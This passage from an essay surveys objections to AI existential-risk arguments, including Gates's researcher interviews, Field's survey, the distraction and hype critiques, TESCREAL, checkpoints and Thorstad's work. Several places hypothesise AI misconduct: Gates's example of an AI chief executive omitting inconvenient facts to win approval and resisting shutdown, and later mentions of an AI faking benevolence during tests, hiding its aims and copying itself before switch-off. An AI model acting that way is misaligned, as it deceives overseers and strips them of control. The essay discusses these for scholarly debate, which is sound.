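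In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, Krueger tried to explain how a busy researcher might dismiss the case without hearing it. Objection lists have no answer to this, because such a researcher has not objected to anything. Krueger suggested eight rules of thumb: only outsiders are worried; prophets of technological doom have a poor record; nobody can say how the disaster would happen; the idea comes from science fiction; nobody can test it; it is too extreme; the AI systems the researcher trains are "dumb as doorknobs"; and the danger is too far off. Sotala's 2007 list had an entry only for the last of these.

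Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so rules like these are reasonable, although the first was false by the time Krueger wrote it down. A senior safety researcher complained in the comments that some of the rules were straw men. Another commenter took the rule about testing more seriously and found two ideas in it. One is that researchers do better work when they quickly find out whether they are right, a concern that had kept the commenter away from AI safety for years. The other is that people should believe only what somebody has already tested, which doesn't help them decide whether to prevent a disaster.

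### Gates's 97 interviews

Krueger was remembering arguments he had taken a side in. Vael Gates, a researcher at Stanford University, collected opinions more systematically. According to the project page, *Interviews*, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so people with strong views on the subject were less likely to volunteer. Most of the interviewees worked at universities, 38 were doctoral students and 87 were men.

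The conversations took place by video and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with what excited and worried people about AI, then put three main questions to them:

1. Will anyone ever build AI with general abilities, such as a system that could do a chief executive's job, and if so, when?
2. Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is that dangerous? Gates's example was an AI chief executive with orders to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, which its designers could not translate into precise mathematics.
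3. Will such systems have an incentive to avoid being shut down or restricted, and is that dangerous? Here the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, so it leaves inconvenient facts out of its memo.

The second question presents the alignment problem. The third presents what Gates called instrumental incentives, which is Omohundro's argument about self-protection.

Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that general AI would arrive. Among those 73, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years, 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years and 18 per cent later still, while 28 per cent gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) Those who thought it would never arrive most often said they could not see it coming from current progress.

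Of the 95 people who answered on the alignment problem, 55 (58 per cent) accepted the argument at some point in the conversation. The margin of error for a sample this size is about ten percentage points either way, so the result does not show whether most researchers agreed. Fifty-eight people called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. On instrumental incentives, 55 of 91 accepted the argument and 51 rejected it, so at least 15 did both. Some of these people may have changed their minds, because Gates argued back, and others may have accepted only part of the argument.

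The common objections to the alignment argument were:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and society copes with them.
- Developers will test systems and fix the faults before releasing them.
- Designers will not give a system an objective that leads to such trouble.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

Interviewees' two most common objections to the instrumental incentives argument were that designers would not train a system in a way that made it resist being shut down, and that humans or other AIs would supervise it.

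Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem than an AI with the wrong goals. Eleven said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia's invasion of Ukraine began during the interviews and may have influenced some of the eleven. Seven said they would need to know what kind of AI it was before they could make it safe. Gates had not asked about any of these points directly, so the numbers probably understate how many people would have agreed with them.

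Most of the objections are predictions about engineering. The interviewees who made them could accept that a powerful system with a bad objective would be dangerous, but they expected somebody to avoid the mistake or catch it. The strongest objection is that testing would catch it, since testing is how engineers make most other products safe. However, testing works only if a system behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards, and an AI faking benevolence would not.

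Gates replied to the comparison with humans that few people have as much power as a very advanced AI might, and that people are far more like one another than they would be like an AI. This is a good reply about ordinary individuals, but it is less complete about companies and armies, which are powerful, often have bad aims, and still operate under some restraint. An objector who cites these examples would have to show that the same restraints would work on something more capable than the people applying them.

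### What the interviews left open

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read the transcripts and tagged the common responses, with some help from Gates. Huang did not work blind, and nobody systematically checked all the tags. The tag for the view that alignment would be solved in the normal course of development covered an especially mixed group of answers. Gates and colleagues published 83 of the transcripts on the *AI Risk Discussions* website, so other researchers can redo the tagging.

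A more serious limitation is that Gates chose which arguments to present. Someone who has just heard that a machine might misunderstand its designers will naturally talk about design. None of the three main questions was about the speed of takeoff, the people warning about AI or who should control it, so the interviews are weak evidence that researchers had no objections on those subjects. Gates asked about policy in only some conversations. Huang tagged 28 people's views on it, and 11 of them said policymakers did not know enough.

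The analysis also found that researchers who accepted both the alignment and the incentives arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, which counts against the idea that only outsiders worry about AI risk. But the analysis tested so many possible connections that some would look strong by chance.

About five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Forty-two (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved. About 45 per cent of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The sceptics may have found more to think about, or some may have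 become more sceptical. None of the 13 people who had shown interest in working on alignment reported doing anything new.

Lukas Trötzmüller then used the interviews to write *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide to the common arguments and counterarguments. The guide also draws on 22 interviews with sceptics in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It is a list of objections, but Trötzmüller could base it on nearly 120 conversations in which people had stated their objections.

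### The 2025 survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey based on Gates's interviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements for people to rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. For the survey, Field defined general AI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

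| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
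| General AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If the same people rated every statement, at least 20 per cent of researchers agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). A person can hold both views by thinking a danger exaggerated but still worth attention, so the top line does not mean that 77 per cent of researchers were alarmed.

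Only about one person in ten replied, and people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. If those who agreed with the top statement were twice as likely to reply as those who did not, the true level of agreement would be about 63 per cent. The differences between groups are even less reliable. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and Field had found most of them through a single fellowship programme.

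Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives and thought researchers should be concerned. The first view resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, except that these respondents were predicting that AIs will be tools, while Karnofsky was recommending that engineers build them that way.

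The survey also asked how well people knew certain ideas from the safety literature. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63 per cent for "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Omohundro's argument. Only 21 per cent knew this idea well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.

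People who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing about it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. In Gates's interviews, a little over 60 per cent of those who had heard of AI alignment accepted the argument for it, but so did a little over half of those who had not.

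Field also had each participant read one of four passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, a dramatic near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people spread over four passages, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, it does not support the idea that sceptics only need a short explanation.

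Later events have weakened the doubt about existing methods more than any other objection. Only 27 per cent of the researchers agreed that these methods could produce general AI, but by the end of 2026 systems built with them had solved major open problems in mathematics.

Field's nine statements leave out misuse, although seventeen people had raised it with Gates. Participants raised it again when they could write in their own words. One wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another was more worried about slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons than about an AI going rogue. Like an FAQ, a survey that offers only a list of objections can miss what bothers people most.

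### Disagreements about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the writings of prominent participants in the debate over AI's future. They argued that people who disagree about that future often disagree about how technology changes society, which knowledge of computing does not settle. Their explanation differs from the view that experts disagree because some of them haven't read the safety literature, in which case more reading should help.

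They called one camp "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Bostrom, for example, made his prediction conditional on superintelligence being technically possible and technological progress continuing. The "skeptics", who can also be strong or weak, doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. The camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological progress follows over the long term.

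Kurzweil answers the third question by saying that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a newer one takes over and grows faster still, so overall progress stays exponential. One of Field's participants objected that anyone who extends such trends far enough will predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is vastly smaller than an atom. Both understand that individual trends end, but they disagree about whether another technology will always take over, and knowing more about today's chips would not settle that.

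This explains why experts with the same training can reach opposite conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern deep learning, has attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed". Evidence, as well as temperament, can change these views. Earlier surveys found that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 significantly changed researchers' views of progress towards human-level AI. Fisher and Severini also set aside the question of whether advanced AI would do harm, so their three questions barely address testing and oversight, which were among the main subjects of dispute in Gates's interviews.

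### Comparison with Sotala's fourteen

The table matches twelve objections from Gates's interviews and Field's survey with the nearest entries in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*.

| Objection in 2022 or 2025 | Nearest entry in 2007 |
|---|---|
| It is too far off to worry about | 9 |
| Current progress will not lead to general AI | 2 |
| Normal development will solve alignment | 10 |
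| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 13, in part |
| Designers will avoid dangerous objectives | None |
| Testing will catch the faults | None |
| People or other AIs will supervise it | None |
| We can always turn it off | None |
| Humans have alignment problems too | None |
| Alignment does not have to be perfect | None |
| Misuse is a bigger problem | None |
| Other large-scale risks are more dangerous | None |

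Sotala anticipated four of the twelve objections, all four about what AI will be like or how it will develop. He missed the objections based on ordinary engineering practice, namely that people choose designs carefully, test the systems, monitor them and switch them off. LeCun and Russell's colleagues had already raised some of these.

Sotala had also raised some of the missing points, though not as objections. He wrote that even an AI that cared about many human values might lack others so obvious that nobody had programmed them in, and might create a society people would find repulsive. This partly answers the claim that alignment does not have to be perfect. He also mentioned that some human philosophers have ideals most people find repulsive, but he saw this as a reason to worry about AI, whereas Gates's interviewees cited human misalignment as a reason not to. On misuse, he granted that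 an AI that merely followed human orders "could be used for vast harm", but he used this to explain why people would want an AI that acted independently.

Several of Sotala's entries do not appear among the common objections in either study. Three are abstract claims that growth has limits, that intelligence does not fit on a single scale, and that no AI will exactly match a human. (The participant who mentioned the Planck length raised a version of the first.) Another four came from people who doubted that anyone could make a superintelligence safe. Sotala answered one of those, "What if the AI misinterprets its goals?", in 2007 on behalf of people who hoped to build Friendly AI. By 2022 Gates was raising the same possibility as a reason for concern, in a question about alignment, and the researchers were explaining why it would not be a problem.

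The tenth entry is the closest match. Sotala had left half of it unanswered: the claim that methods for dealing with AI would turn up. Fifteen years later, that claim was one of the common reasons researchers gave Gates for rejecting the alignment argument.

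## Objections from scholars and critics since 2021

The AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 mostly disputed claims about what machines would do. In the public debate that followed, critics more often objected to the warnings themselves, asking who benefited from them, what other issues they drew attention away from, and what beliefs lay behind them.

Two short texts provoked much of this criticism. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, which received more than 30,000 signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it.

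### The distraction objection

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other, weakens the case for regulation and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

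Other critics had already responded to the pause letter in similar terms. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, attributed AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* also cited environmental damage, including the estimated 360,000 gallons of water a medium-sized data centre uses each day for cooling.

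The strongest version concerns urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war involving a nuclear power and climate change were already under way. It added that the company heads among the signatories should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a danger ten years away is still urgent if preparing takes ten years. Sotala gave roughly this answer in 2007 to people who thought it was too early to start.

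*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the argument became a conflict between two camps. People who study bias, inequality and the treatment of workers complained that companies had fired some of them for raising these problems and now paid for alignment research instead. Alignment researchers complained that their critics used words like "fetish" in place of arguments, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The main underlying disagreement was about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, which Dale Carrico and Nick Tarleton had also disagreed about in 2007.

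Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the distraction objection as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
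2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect in the first premise, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. They found little support for the premise. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the reverse of what we would expect if the objection were right. They also doubted the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others, but they accepted that some distraction was possible. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

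Their reconstruction makes the objection easier to refute than it needs to be, because a critic can argue directly from limited resources. If a regulator with ten experts moves four of them to catastrophic risk, only six remain for everything else, though other work loses no staff if the warnings persuade the government to hire four more. Newsom's record is not enough to tell which of these happened, since nobody knows what he would have signed without the debate about extinction.

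### The experiments of 2024

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

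As one would expect, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
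|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If the warnings distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is negative, and that result did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The unadjusted figures for that experiment put the effect on impact between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely. People in every group also thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones.

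This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people who rate dangers one at a time can rate them all highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The study's title therefore overstates its findings, as does the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

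The objection seems to have reached policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article also gives a version of the objection from the global South, where misinformation had already done damage in Kenya and people may see extinction as the preoccupation of rich countries.

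Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied to *Nature* that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people may ignore it. His rough standard was commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average. He also recalled the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches while NASA's engineers estimated about one in 100. He argued that *Nature*'s editors had no comparable expertise behind their dismissal.

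He is right that they had not earned their confidence. But a person can accept a substantial risk of extinction and still think that a particular campaign against it takes too much from other work. Several authors tried to remove the conflict by treating present harms and extinction risk together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing present harms as well. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that present harms can make other existential risks worse. That gives both camps a reason to work on some of the same problems, but not all. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased material out of training data, which may do nothing to stop a takeover.

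None of the objection lists from 2001 to 2011 included the distraction objection, although Carrico was making it while Sotala and McCabe were writing their lists. Yampolskiy included a version in 2021 but did not answer it. The objection has become stronger because there is now public money and political attention to compete for.

### The charge of hype

When the extinction statement appeared, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The objection is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Baker and includes his list of present harms.

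The charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists ways in which companies gain from talk of extinction whether or not they believe it: the work sounds important to recruits, and investors who expect AI to be immensely powerful put in more money. Academics who sincerely repeat the warnings may therefore help the companies by accident. (Critics add that the companies also hope to shape regulation in their own favour.)

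Swoboda and colleagues replied that nobody has shown that the warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. They added that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. OpenAI staff had complained to regulators that the company used restrictive agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, which would make little sense if the company wanted as much alarm as possible.

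The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, sell a product that people buy for its power. A warning about extinction helps these companies by suggesting that AI is powerful, but hurts them by suggesting that it is dangerous. Which effect is larger probably depends on the audience, since investors may focus mainly on the power and legislators on the danger.

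The objection that warnings about AI risk are hype is new. It isn't in the early lists because it depends on the people who give the warnings also selling the product. Hype may help to explain why rich companies repeat the warnings, but it can't explain where they came from, because the Singularity Institute was making them when it had little money and no industry to promote.

### TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, coined the term "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres argues that for a longtermist the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be the "nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people", rather than the eight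 billion deaths. Torres argues that this belief gives anyone who holds it a reason to neglect or even harm people alive today.

Much of this is historically accurate, since the early objection lists came out of transhumanism. The writers' shared outlook helps explain why they left out politics and present harms, but it does not show that they were wrong about machines.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan granted that the label identifies assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both expect AI to determine the course of the future. Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

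Academic critics have made the same mistake. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say Andreessen's political connections helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although he is among the best-known opponents of slowing AI down. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold, poorly supported claims, definitions of AI that rely on consciousness, and little about infrastructure or corporate power. Their findings are a fair warning about the journals, but they excluded blogs and books, where people had worked out most of the argument. MIRI's FAQ had also already set consciousness aside as irrelevant.

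Brennan's best point is that the two sides disagree mainly about facts. Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argued that this figure alone should lead longtermists to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists worry more about AI because they think it is more likely to kill everyone, and within the lifetimes of many people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, without counting anyone unborn. The case for concern about AI therefore doesn't need longtermism, and the TESCREAL criticism doesn't refute it.

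The essay is weaker where Brennan attacks Torres's hope that economic growth and technological innovation will end. That hope may be worse than anything in transhumanism, but criticising it does not defend transhumanism.

The criticism is stronger against the concept of existential risk. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom's 2002 definition counts failure to reach technological maturity as an existential disaster. That puts a fair and sustainable society with little new technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who would be happy to live in that society has good reason to reject the category. Swoboda and colleagues avoid the problem by using "existential risk" to mean extinction.

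McCabe's entry on the Rapture and the question about a "doomsday cult" on the list pasted for Muehlhauser were early forms of this objection, but they concerned wishful thinking and fanaticism. None of the lists from 2001 to 2011 had an entry on whether concern for vast numbers of future people could justify harming present ones.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

Some of Gates's interviewees had worried more about misuse than about an AI with the wrong goals. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a popular argument along these lines, which they called the argument from human frailty. In outline:

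1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by guarding against those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

The last step does not follow, because guarding against the relevant failings may require studying takeovers. Suppose a company releases an AI that hides its aims during testing. The company was careless, in a sense, but telling it to take more care won't help unless someone has worked out how to detect hidden aims. If a defender insists that every disaster involves some human failing, the first premise becomes true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues accept the more modest claim that better regulation of ordinary failings would reduce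 many serious risks.

They also examined the checkpoints argument, that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. People would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version in his advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that until the economy runs without people, a superintelligence would need humans to supply its energy and chips, so it would protect them as humans protect the plants that make their oxygen.

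Suppose there are five checkpoints and people have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2 to the fifth power). But if one mistake, such as failing to recognise that the AI is dangerous, would defeat all five, the chance of failure stays at 20 per cent. The dispute is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

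Swoboda and colleagues dismissed the later checkpoints because a superintelligence could make money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. That conclusion follows almost directly from defining a superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything. It applies less to the weaker systems that come first, which people might catch. Their doubts about the earliest checkpoint are more persuasive. Developers may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous. If they did, they would still have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

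Sotala's list had no entry for the objection that people could just switch an AI off, which Stuart Russell answered later. Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday machine is much the same as the relinquishment that Yudkowsky rejected in 2001 and now recommends. But Pinker's reason is the opposite, since he thinks not building one is easy enough that nobody need worry.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

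The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offered a rival view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*. They described their thesis as an account of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that society adopts gradually, not as something like a new species. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them.

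The prediction relies on a distinction between what a model can do and what people do with it. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separated the invention of methods such as language models, the development of products such as code editors, and diffusion, in which people start using a product and change their work to suit it. Even if invention is fast, companies still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

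A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, drew the policy implication that whatever people do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong target. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about the Singularity Institute's research. On the other side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them.

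Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and disappointed many users. In a guide published in their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis, and asked how good anyone's evidence could be if one product changed their mind. This was consistent, because a claim about decades of gradual adoption shouldn't depend on a single release. But it also means that an impressive release wouldn't count against the thesis, so critics need to know what evidence would. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that opposing worldviews can each "seem tautological" to the people who hold them.

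The journalist Derek Thompson revived the debate in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, where growth was average and unemployment low, but disagreed about AI's dangers. Developers keep discovering abilities they had not predicted, some of them useful for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and he thought this justified extraordinary action by governments, including limits on what companies may release.

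In a reply of 21 May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures. They said that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They argued that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has been enormously expensive even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rival states can match the best models within months. They preferred "resilience", strengthening society's defences in many places so that no single barrier has to hold, but accepted that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

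The reply contains an important concession, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI system that acts against its instructions, and of an AI company that uses its own models for research. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but a much weaker reason to rule out a loss of control.

The next day, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that student versions of such systems are easy to find online, and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help, and called for independent tests. So they have acknowledged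 a good deal of progress in capability without changing their view of its consequences.

Parts of the thesis are old. Sotala answered the claim that progress would be gradual in his tenth entry, and the claim that nobody would put machines in charge in his fourteenth. The step-by-step account of diffusion and the proposal for resilience are new to this debate. The early lists contained many suggestions for making the machine safe but almost none for making society harder to damage.

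### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the most detailed case that AI progress will slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denied that they would then improve themselves fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind.

He began with how much growth an explosion needs. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take about 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would need twenty. In a model of Bostrom's, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt anything like this:

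- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, the point Sotala had made with Amdahl's law.
- Energy, money and the size of atoms set physical limits.
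- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

Thorstad then examined the opposing arguments. Chalmers had supported his claim that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in design ability with one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replied that an example from the first days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement.

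Bostrom's argument has more structure. The speed at which intelligence *I* grows is the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If the AI does the designing, effort grows with *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *I*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom's explosion requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/*I*, which gives

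d*I*/d*t* = *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*²,

the same form as Yudkowsky's equation of 2008. To justify the falling recalcitrance, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and supposed that researchers had achieved it with constant effort. They had not. Economists found that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. And a chip with 33 million times as many transistors as one from 1972 has not made computers 33 million times as intelligent.

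This is a strong reply to Bostrom and Chalmers, who had given little evidence for the growth their arguments needed, but it is a less complete case that no explosion will happen. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the one before. In Sotala's series of ever-faster models, 15 per cent more work per model would stretch the total from four years to about 4.7. Preventing the explosion would require each model to take at least 100 per cent more work than the last, so ideas becoming harder to find at the rate seen in chips would not be enough on its own.

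Bottlenecks matter more, because Sotala's series holds only if faster computers speed up every part of the research. If half of each two-year step is spent building factories and waiting for experiments, no step can take less than a year.

The evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale. Each additional 400 points on the standard rating system multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad could answer that his opponents should say which scale measures intelligence, and they have not agreed on one.

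Thorstad's objection is an old one, but he supports it with much better evidence. The first objection on Sotala's list was that growth has limits, and Hanson argued to Yudkowsky in 2008 that returns would diminish. The usual reply in the lists was that any limits were probably far above human level. Thorstad asked how quickly progress would slow before reaching them.

His argument also does not rule out much of the danger. Machines only somewhat better than people could do great damage if millions of copies ran at once, and Yudkowsky had said that a two-year takeoff would be enough for his case. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and to the "AI 2027" scenario, therefore also disputes the later steps, from superintelligence to lethal misalignment.

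## Objections to regulation in 2003 and in the 2020s

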